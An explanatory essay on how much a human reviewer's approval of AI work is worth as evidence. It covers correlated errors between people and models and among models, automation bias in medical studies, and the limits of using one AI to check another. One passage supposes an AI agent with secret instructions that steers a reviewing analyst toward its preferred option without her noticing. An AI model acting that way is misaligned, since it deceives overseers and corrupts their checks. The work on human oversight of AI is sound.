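Some professions ask reviewers to set the earlier verdict aside. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* (2020), argues that experts serve the public better when other experts' opinions don't directly influence their own. An expert may still read a colleague's evidence and arguments, as long as she weighs them herself rather than just taking the colleague's word.

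Linda Zagzebski objects that it is irrational to ignore people whom you have as much reason to trust as yourself. Dellsén replies that what an expert believes can differ from what she accepts when she speaks as an expert. A doctor who gives a second opinion may privately put a lot of weight on the first diagnosis but report only what the symptoms and test results support. The analyst would do well to follow the same practice. She may sensibly believe the 25% partly because the AI is usually right, but the manager already knows the AI's record. If that record also influences her sign-off, he is likely to count it twice.

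Dellsén's argument for autonomy also includes the proof that Wright criticised. The proof assumes that a more independent group and a less independent one are equally likely to agree on a true hypothesis, and that each expert has a counterpart in the other group who is equally likely to accept the hypothesis.

Dellsén's result depends heavily on his assumption that independent experts and experts who influence each other agree equally often on truths. Suppose there are 100 true hypotheses and 100 false ones, and each expert accepts 80 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones. Two experts whose judgements are conditionally independent will both accept 64 true hypotheses and 4 false ones, so about 94% of the hypotheses they both accept are true. Two experts who influence each other will both accept more hypotheses, say 76 instead of 68. Dellsén's assumption implies that the eight extra hypotheses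 are all false, which lowers the share of true ones to 84%. If the eight were all true, the share would rise slightly, to almost 95%. Dellsén defends his assumption by saying that it gives both groups the same level of expertise, but Wright points out that one could defend the assumption that they agree equally often on falsehoods in the same way.

Wright values autonomy because different people raise different criticisms. If an expert called Iris accepts a hypothesis just because her colleague Jill does, nobody raises the objections that only Iris would have thought of. Wright calls the benefit of having more viewpoints "critical triangulation" and acknowledges that groups may not always get it.

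It also supports a weaker conclusion than Dellsén wanted. An analyst who thinks of more objections will approve wrong work less often, but she may also approve correct work less often. Her approval becomes stronger evidence only if her approval rate for wrong work falls by a larger proportion than her approval rate for correct work.

Critical triangulation doesn't require reviewers to work in isolation. By explaining their reasoning to each other, Iris and Jill might rule out alternatives that neither could have ruled out alone. Barnett shows that some dependent agreement is stronger evidence than independent agreement. Suppose Beth and Chad are each right five times in six, but have such different strengths that they never get the same problem wrong. Then whenever they agree, they must be right. Although few real pairs are that well matched, an analyst who knows how the retailer records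 its sales could complement an AI that writes flawless code but doesn't know that customers who bought nothing have no rows in the data.

### What reading the AI's answer costs and gains

Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018), in *Integrating dependent evidence*, quantify the effect of one expert seeing another's report. Each expert has a 20% chance of being wrong about a yes-or-no question whose two answers start out equally likely. They assume that reading a correct report halves that chance to 10% and reading a mistaken one doubles it to 40%. If the AI wrote the report and the analyst may have read it, the manager's confidence in the analyst's answer should be as follows.

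| What the manager hears | Analyst worked alone | Analyst had read the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the analyst's answer | 80% | 84% |
| The analyst disagrees with the AI | 50% | 60% |
| The analyst agrees with the AI | 94% | 90% |

Reading the AI's answer makes the analyst more accurate, because the AI is usually right. Her disagreement also becomes stronger evidence that the AI is wrong, since she seldom rejects a correct answer she has seen. But her agreement becomes weaker evidence that the AI is right, because she repeats 40% of its mistakes and would have made only 20% of them alone. Since a sign-off is agreement, the manager would prefer that she hadn't seen the AI's answer. Even so, her approval substantially raises his confidence in that answer, from 80% to 90%.

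These figures depend heavily on the assumed error rates, and Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that how to choose those rates is an open question. If the analyst repeated 90% of the AI's mistakes, her approval would be worthless as evidence, although she would still be right 74% of the time. If reading the AI's code exposed its mistakes, so that she repeated only 10% of them, her approval would raise the manager's confidence to about 97%, which is higher than if she had worked alone.

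Repeating the same test can also be more informative than it seems. Pilditch and colleagues (2025) discuss a result by Bovens and Hartmann about scientific instruments. Positive results from two different instruments usually support a hypothesis better than two from the same one. But if a scientist suspects that an instrument is producing noise, a repeated result makes this less likely, so it may be stronger evidence than a result from a new instrument. Likewise, rerunning the AI's script is nearly useless for finding the missing customers, but it could reassure a manager who suspected the AI of making up its figures.

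The same paper compares two friends who predict a storm from the same weather report with two who each saw a different one. In either case, hearing from one friend raises a listener's confidence from 50% to 68%. Hearing the second friend agree raises it to 82% if they saw different reports, but only to 76% if they saw the same one. When both saw the same report, the second friend mainly confirms what was in it, much as an analyst who uses the AI's database mainly confirms what the database contains.

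The calculation becomes harder when the manager hears only from an analyst who has already combined several sources. If she consulted two AI systems that rely on the same sources, he can't tell from her verdict whether she allowed for the overlap. Pilditch and colleagues show that the usual Bayesian model doesn't solve this problem, because he would have to enter the reliability of her verdict himself, and that figure would already have to include the right allowance for the overlap.

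### Do readers discount dependent opinions?

In their 2018 experiment, Pilditch and colleagues told 200 Americans about two experts, Bailey and Campbell, who were investigating a plane crash that might have been sabotage. In one scenario, Bailey accidentally saw Campbell's report before finishing her own, and in the other she didn't. Participants judged which scenario more strongly supported sabotage. They also estimated how a correct or mistaken report from Campbell would affect Bailey's error rate, so the researchers could calculate which answer each participant's assumptions implied.

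When both experts reported sabotage, participants correctly gave higher probabilities in the independent scenario. Even then, fewer than half chose the scenario their own assumptions favoured. When only Bailey had reported, or when the experts disagreed, about a third did, which is no better than guessing among the three possible answers. Pilditch and colleagues conclude that people dislike dependence even when it helps.

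That experiment put the two scenarios side by side, which drew attention to the difference between them. A manager sees one approval at a time. *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence* (Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado, 2024) came closer to the manager's situation by giving each of 80 people one case with dependent reports and a different case with independent reports. In the medical case, one doctor diagnosed a tumour and a second agreed, either after reading the first doctor's report or without knowing that it existed. When asked, participants recognised that a second doctor who had read the report depended on it. But on average, dependence had no significant effect on how likely they thought the tumour was.

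This may have happened because participants underestimated how much a report sways the person who reads it, not because they reasoned badly. The researchers also built a model from each participant's own assumptions about how one expert's report would affect the other's, and those models showed no effect of dependence either. Participants who thought the dependence was strong did treat the evidence as more redundant.

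Earlier findings are mixed, according to Strittmatter and colleagues. In some experiments people relied too heavily on a consensus even when they knew its members had depended on one another, while in others they gave more weight to informants who hadn't seen each other's opinions. In a 2020 study by Pilditch's group, participants who had favoured independent reports largely ignored dependence once the two investigators differed in reliability, as an AI and its reviewer usually will. The sources in these stories were human experts, and participants knew exactly who had read what. The manager sees only the word "Approved", so he has even less to prompt him to discount it.

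### Vetting the AI and checking the report

In another version of Barnett's exam, Chad doesn't check Beth's answer but copies it only after satisfying himself that she is good at logic. Lackey would count this as autonomous reliance, and Coady might call it meta-expertise. Barnett agrees that Chad can add evidence if an onlooker doesn't know what he thinks of Beth. Seeing him copy her shows that he thinks well of her, which is a reason to trust her answer. If the onlooker already knows Chad's opinion of her, the copying adds nothing, because his good opinion would support Beth's answers just as much if he had missed the exam.

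A reviewer can vet an AI in the same way. Suppose the analyst spends a week running the AI on 50 old campaigns whose results the retailer already knows. It gets 47 right, and from then on she approves everything it produces. Her test gives the manager a reason to be about 94% confident in the AI's next report. But she could have emailed him the test result without opening the report on the discount offer. Once he knows that result, he learns nothing more from her approvals, and he can't use them to pick out the 6% or so of reports that are wrong.

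He needs evidence about this report from someone who would probably have rejected it if it were wrong. Approval from an analyst who approves 95% of correct reports and 20% of wrong ones would raise his confidence from 94% to about 98.7%. Even the 94% holds only if the old campaigns resemble the new one. If the retailer's earlier databases had a row for every customer, including those who bought nothing, the AI could have done well on all 50 campaigns and still got the discount offer wrong.

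## Do people and AI systems miss the same errors?

The analyst's catch rate fell when the retailer bought a better AI, because a larger share of the remaining errors were ones she tends to miss. The same thing can happen when an AI checks its own work. Suppose the retailer's AI drafts 1,000 analyses, 500 of which contain an error, and the analyst would catch 400 of those errors. Before she sees the drafts, the AI checks them and fixes 370 of the errors she would have caught and 30 of those she would have missed. She then catches only 30 of the 100 that remain.

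Her catch rate is therefore 80% on errors in general and 30% on the errors the AI leaves. If she still approves 95% of correct work, she approves 855 correct analyses and 70 wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 95/70, or about 1.36. Her approval raises the manager's confidence from 90% to about 92.4%, compared with 97.7% when she caught 80% of the errors.

Breast cancer screening shows a similar drop. In many programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists give second readings of mammograms from 220 women, after either an AI system or another radiologist had marked the suspicious areas. The second readers found 88% of the cancers overall. When the first reader had missed a cancer, they found it 20 out of 52 times, or 38%. Some of those cancers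 were probably hard for anyone to see, and the second readers could see the first reader's marks, which may have drawn their attention elsewhere. The 38% also combines cancers missed by the AI system with cancers missed by radiologists.

### Programmers who never spoke to each other

People can make the same mistakes without seeing each other's work. This mattered to software engineers in the 1980s because some were relying on N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will very rarely fail on the same input. The Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps.

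In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed on those million tests, and all but four gave the right output more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, compared with about 126 expected if programs with the same failure rates had failed independently.

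Some of the shared bugs came from the same gap in reasoning. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points line up. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Programs from different universities also failed together, so a shared classroom can't explain all the joint failures.

Knight and Leveson offer several possible explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and when they asked the students which parts had given them trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Compilers and tests may also tend to catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. The analyst is in a similar position, since the AI's own checks remove the errors she would have caught.

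Knight and Leveson tested only one problem, and they say N-version programming may still be useful, though less reliable than the independence assumption implies. Some proponents of the method disputed the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. When these programs were run on a million further inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they failed independently. The most common bug was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs measured the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than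 the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared across agents from different companies and across programming languages.

Having three programs vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, a single program that failed over 10,000 times accounted for more than half of the 387, and two better programs could usually outvote it. Voting gives little protection when most of the programs share a mistake, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

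### People and models on the same questions

These experiments compared people with people and AI with AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of people with AI. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online, on 3,957 questions with known answers. Some questions were factual. Others were about whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, or whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive. At least three people answered each question, and the researchers used the most common answer as the human answer.

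People got 62.5% of the questions right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 65.3%, but they often succeeded on different questions. Only the people were right on 12.7% of all questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. A referee who always picked the right answer when either side had it would have scored 78.0%.

Both were wrong on the remaining 22% of the questions. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 13%. Shi and colleagues also measured the overlap as a correlation, which is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when two judges fail on exactly the same questions. On the questions they held back for testing, the correlation was 0.41 between people and Sonnet, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. So people and models tend to miss the same things, though not as much as two models do.

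Without AI assistance, people were right on only 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, compared with about 76% of those it got right. With assistance, they did even worse on the models' errors. In one method, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with a short reason for each, and the person chose the final answer. Accuracy on Sonnet's errors fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In the other method, Gemini broke the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. These drops were not visible in overall accuracy, which hardly changed (61.7% with the first method and 64.5% with the second) because people did better on the questions the models got right.

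In one of the more extreme cases, a chatbot had told a user that his demographic group was less likely to have eating disorders, which assumed that he was male. When he asked about his gender, it replied that it had no information. The correct verdict was that this reply was deceptive, and all three people who worked unaided said so. Sonnet's suggestions included both verdicts, with a tidy argument that the reply was truthful, and two of the three people who saw the suggestions chose the wrong verdict.

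Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational. They ran the assisted and unassisted conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random, so differences between the two groups may account for part of the drop. On two of the eight question sets, the models whose errors they counted could search the web, while the versions that helped people couldn't. Randomised experiments on the effect of seeing an AI's answer first are better evidence of cause.

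### What would their agreement have been worth?

Shi and colleagues don't report likelihood ratios, but their figures allow rough estimates. Participants answered questions rather than approving a model's work, so the calculation treats giving the same answer as the model as approval. It also assumes that every question had two possible answers, which means that a person and a model who were both wrong must have given the same answer. Under these assumptions, people working unaided would have agreed with 76.3% of Sonnet's correct answers and 63.3% of its wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.20.

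| Model and kind of help | People right when the model was right | People right when the model was wrong | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Confidence after agreement, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no help | 76% | 36.7% | 1.20 | 91.6% |
| Sonnet, suggested answers | 84% | 20.6% | 1.05 | 90.5% |
| Gemini, no help | 78% | 36.2% | 1.22 | 91.6% |
| Gemini, smaller questions | 89% | 21.8% | 1.14 | 91.1% |

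These ratios are lower bounds. Many of the questions had more than two possible answers, so a person and a model could both be wrong and still disagree. People would therefore have endorsed fewer of the model's errors than the calculation assumes.

Even so, people's agreement with Sonnet was much weaker evidence than it could have been, because the same questions were difficult for both. If people had been right 62.5% of the time regardless of whether Sonnet was, the same calculation would have given a ratio of about 1.67, and their agreement would have raised a reader's confidence from 90% to about 93.8%.

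The ratio of 1.20 can't be assumed to hold for every reviewer. Shi and colleagues chose material on which a screening model scored below 70%, and their participants were online workers, not specialists in the subjects they judged. The experts in *EduPanel* achieved a ratio of about 1.6, but on errors that had been planted. An analyst who knows the retailer's database might do better than either group on the errors that matter to her manager.

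### Errors that one side catches more often

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of question. On household tasks that named specific objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But Sonnet correctly accepted 15 safe tasks that people refused, while people correctly accepted only one that Sonnet refused. People were more cautious, which made them useful for catching unsafe tasks but also led them to refuse more safe ones.

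In principle, a manager could learn where people are more accurate than the model and rely on their verdicts there. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of doing this automatically, mostly by comparing how confident the person and the model were. Across 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and answer sources, even the best rule for each did slightly worse on average than always using whichever source was more accurate. A model's uncertainty also wasn't a reliable guide to when people would do better. When Sonnet answered the same question inconsistently, people resolved more of the disagreements correctly on questions about culture, but Sonnet resolved more of them correctly on reasoning puzzles.

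People may have a more consistent advantage at noticing what is missing. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave. Missing content accounted for 24.6% of the human comments and 5.4% of the AI comments. When both reviewed the same AI-written file, people caught something the AI had missed in 78% of cases. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Seven of the errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions of information that the paper should have contained. The customers missing from the retailer's database are also an omission, so an analyst who asks what should be there but isn't could be especially valuable.

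AI systems also notice things that people overlook. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge the individual criticisms in human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. About 26% of the AI systems' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. In mammography, *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* found that the cancers an AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that people missed. That study looked at only 26 cancers, chosen because the AI and the human readers had disagreed about them. It is evidence that the two have different weaknesses, but it can't be used to estimate how many cancers both would miss.

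### Checking one AI with another

An analyst short of time may ask a second AI system whether the first one's report is right, and approve it if the second agrees. Most measurements suggest that this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. So replacing both systems with more accurate ones should leave fewer errors, but the second system may be less likely to catch those that remain.

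Models also tend to make the same errors in other kinds of work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best single model was right on 90.5% of the questions. A vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

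Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much such overlap matters. Suppose one model accepts a share $p_1$ of false claims, a second accepts a share $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$. The share of false claims that both accept is

$$P(\text{both accept}\mid\text{false})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

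If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both accept 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both accept 4.6%, which is nearly half of the 10% that the first model accepted. The second model therefore catches 90% of false claims in general but only 54% of those the first model accepted, much as the analyst's catch rate fell from 80% to 30%.

Choosing a second AI from a different developer may do little to reduce the number of errors that both AIs miss. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models, using simple classifiers to infer from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but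 the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A less closely related model can make more errors of its own, which may cancel the benefit. An analyst should therefore check a second system's accuracy on this kind of work before considering who developed it.

Adding more systems gives diminishing returns. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine verdicts contained about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth between four and six independent votes. But the study treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct, which probably inflates the estimate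 for humans.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, found that the correlations between pairs of models understate how often all the models get a question wrong. No method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on such a question.

A second AI can be much more useful if the analyst asks it for problems instead of a verdict. In Litvak's test, the best single system found 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together found 93. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a smaller gain, from 71.6% for the best model to 83.3% for several combined. These results are compatible with the disappointing votes, because a vote needs most of the systems to notice an error, while a combined list needs only one. The list also includes every system's false alarms, which Litvak didn't count, so somebody has to work out which complaints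 are right. Planted errors may also be easier to find than the ones an AI leaves in its own work.

If the second AI objects that the retailer's data covers only 700 customers, the analyst can count the rows herself, so that AI's usual reliability doesn't matter. If it reports that everything looks fine, its reasoning is harder to check. Shi and colleagues' figures imply that, on the questions they held back for testing, Gemini was right on about 24% of those Sonnet got wrong, while unaided people were right on about 37%. Under the same two-answer assumption as before, Gemini's agreement with Sonnet would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.12, and people's agreement about 1.24.

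When the analyst tells her manager that a second AI confirmed the 25%, he should ask what data she gave it. If she gave it only the same database, it could easily repeat the first AI's mistake. If she also gave it the list of all 2,000 customers in the comparison, it would have had a chance to notice that 1,300 of them were missing.

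## What does seeing the AI's answer first do to a reviewer's judgement?

Shi and colleagues found that people caught fewer of an AI's errors after seeing its suggestions, but they couldn't rule out that these people differed in other ways from those who worked alone. Medical researchers have run better-controlled experiments, in which they control when the AI is wrong and sometimes randomise when its answer appears. Wrong advice misled many of the doctors in these experiments. But in other studies, doctors hardly used the AI's advice even when it would have helped them.

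### Following the AI and overlooking what it overlooked

Automation bias takes two forms. A commission error is following wrong advice despite contrary information, and an omission error is failing to act because the AI gave no prompt (van Zyl, 2026, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*).

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen, can lead to both. An analyst who starts with only the question and the database has to work out an average, so she has to decide whom to count. An analyst who starts with the report only has to decide whether 25% is right. She will probably check that $50 is 25% more than $40, and perhaps that the database contains 300 buyers in one group and 400 in the other. These checks succeed and make her more confident, although they would have succeeded whether or not the offer worked. *Challenges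 for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process in doctors, who anchor on the AI's output and then look for reasons to confirm it.

A small eye-tracking experiment suggests that an AI's answer even changes where people look. Sánchez (2026) recounts in *Augmentation or erosion?* that ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. They found a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they read without it, and 39% when they read with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers looked at these cases less often and for less time with the AI.

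This makes a radiologist's sign-off much weaker evidence for anyone relying on it. Here, a sign-off means agreeing that a scan is clear when the AI has marked nothing. The share of AI-missed cancers that readers signed off as clear rose from 29% to 61%. If they agreed with 95% of correct all-clears in both conditions (an assumed figure), the likelihood ratio of their agreement would have fallen from about 3.3 to about 1.6. The researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors and tested only ten readers, so the exact numbers may not carry over to ordinary screening.

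### When the suggestion is wrong

The best-known experiment on commission errors also concerns mammograms. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard BI-RADS categories, which help doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

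The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The rates were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

These drops overstate the harm that the wrong suggestions did. Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment compares wrong advice with right advice. The correct suggestions may have widened the gap by helping the radiologists, who might also have misread some of the 12 mammograms without the wrong suggestions. The very experienced group also had only five members, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

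The same problem affects *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial of doctors who used a language model. According to Sánchez, 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of AI training worked through six written cases, and could consult or ignore the model's suggestions. Half were given unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had put serious mistakes into three of the six. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the first group scored 84.9% and the second scored 14 percentage points lower. The second group's leading diagnosis was also right less often, by 18.3 percentage points.

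So the training didn't fully protect these physicians from the planted mistakes. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. The trial also had no group working without the model, so we can't know how many of those mistakes the physicians would have made by themselves.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) both with and without AI. On the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 7 of 30 when they saw the AI's markings. The count fell from 18 to 14 for the moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for the very experienced. These groups are tiny, but the false alarms clearly changed the minds of some readers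 who would otherwise have been right.

### Does it help to judge first?

Reaching a verdict before seeing the AI's would be enough to protect a reviewer's judgement if anchoring were the only problem. Schlicker and colleagues tested this approach with 48 physicians and final-year medical students, with students making up more than a third of the group. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half listened first, wrote down an answer and their confidence in it, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

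The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then lowered its accuracy in steps, from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last ten. The physicians' final accuracy also fell, from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten.

Judging first didn't improve accuracy. In the last block, the physicians who had judged first got 52% right, and those who had seen the AI's answer first got 65%. Every AI recommendation in that block was wrong, so these figures are also the shares of AI errors that each group caught, and the physicians who judged first let through 48%.

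The physicians' first, independent answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, and in the last block they were more accurate than the final answers. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, accuracy could fall between the first and final answers only if physicians replaced correct answers with the AI's incorrect ones. A manager who saw only the final answers would not have seen the more accurate work the physicians had done independently.

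The physicians seem to have doubted themselves more than they doubted the AI. Their confidence in their first answers dropped during the experiment, although those answers were no less accurate. It also dropped sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% may have led physicians to question their own judgement when they disagreed with the AI. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

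The experiment shows that an early independent judgement offers little protection if the reviewer is free to abandon it before signing off. It doesn't show that judging first does harm. The two groups didn't differ overall, the blocks always came in the same order, and in the last block the researchers had paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction. Whether a review procedure can make better use of that first judgement comes up later.

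### Doctors who barely listen

Dermatologists in another study did almost the opposite. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed 24 pictures of skin lesions to 223 dermatologists. For each picture, the dermatologist rated the lesion on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", saw the AI's rating on the same scale, and could then change their own. The researchers said that the AI was 80% accurate and made it wrong on five of the 24 lesions.

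Dermatologists kept a right answer 85.6% of the time when the AI was wrong, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 10% of the time. Researchers call following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance, and these dermatologists mostly under-relied. Although the AI was right far more often than they were, it raised their accuracy by only about one percentage point.

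Other specialists have also resisted good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. The AI gave every severe case a high probability of being severe. Without the AI, the cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases, and with it they did only slightly better. Most of their mistakes were in a less obvious form of the disease, and those persisted even though the AI had pointed to the correct diagnosis.

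Sánchez reports a similar result with a language model. Fifty physicians worked on difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test why the physicians gained so little from access. They may have prompted GPT-4 badly or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from real consultations by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who had none. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans. This counts against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong, so we can't infer their catch rate.

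Under-reliance is bad for patients when their doctors don't take good advice, but it does much less damage to a sign-off as evidence. A dermatologist who ignores the AI is giving her own opinion. When that opinion matches the AI's, anyone relying on her sign-off gets a second judgement that the AI didn't influence, though its value depends on her skill.

Seeing the AI's advice explains only a small share of the AI errors that dermatologists failed to correct in Küper and colleagues' study. The AI was wrong in 1,115 cases, and the dermatologists' final answers failed to correct it in 625 of them. In 543 of those 625, or nearly nine tenths, the dermatologist had already been wrong before seeing the advice. In the other 82, the dermatologist gave up a correct answer after seeing it. Someone who looked only at the final answers could easily have blamed all 625 on automation bias.

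The dermatologists' unaided accuracy was 51% on the lesions the AI got wrong and 67% on the others. The researchers had picked the AI's errors at random, so they probably fell on harder lesions by chance. With a real AI, we should expect some overlap between its errors and people's, as the comparison of people and Sonnet suggested.

### Would a colleague's wrong answer do the same?

Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Part of what looks like a particular tendency to follow AI may therefore be how people use any advice when they are unsure.

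Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether 1,339 Greek teachers responded differently to a proposed mark when it was attributed to an AI rather than a colleague. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. Others saw an exercise with only one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly assigned the attribution, then asked the teachers for their own mark.

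When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers missed the fair mark by an average of about 1.4 points if they thought the proposal came from a colleague and about 1.6 if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, believing it came from an AI increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too lenient, teachers missed by 1.8 to 1.9 points, and the supposed source made no significant difference.

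This evidence is mixed. The AI label made teachers correct an error less fully in only one direction, and that effect was small compared with the errors they made under either label. Those larger errors look like anchoring, since anyone could have counted the correct answers. But all the teachers saw the 5, so we can't tell from this experiment how close their marks would have been without it. We also can't learn much from it about harder work, where the right answer isn't next to the wrong one.

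An AI could also steer a reviewer when no answer is wrong. Suppose an AI agent has secret instructions to favour one of several defensible options, and an analyst reviewing its work adopts its choice. If her manager took her choice as independent support for the agent's, he would be counting the agent's preference twice. He would struggle to discover this, because she could give good reasons for the choice.

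### What was the reviewers' agreement worth?

In most of these experiments, participants gave a diagnosis or a mark. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, used a task closer to approving AI work. They had 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, accept or reject an AI's recommendation in each of 21 short cases. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were wrong. The clinicians accepted 83.5% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones, which gives their approval a likelihood ratio of about 1.67.

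The clinicians had some sense of which recommendations were wrong. Before they learned the correct answer, they rated their trust in the wrong ones about three quarters of a point lower on a seven-point scale, but they then accepted half of them anyway.

The figures from Dratsch and colleagues and from Küper and colleagues allow similar estimates if giving the same answer as the AI counts as approval. The last column again assumes that the reader starts out 90% confident in the AI's work.

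| Reviewers | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, inexperienced (Dratsch and colleagues) | 79.7% | up to 80.2% | 0.99 | 89.9% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | up to 75.2% | 1.08 | 90.7% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | up to 54.5% | 1.51 | 93.1% |
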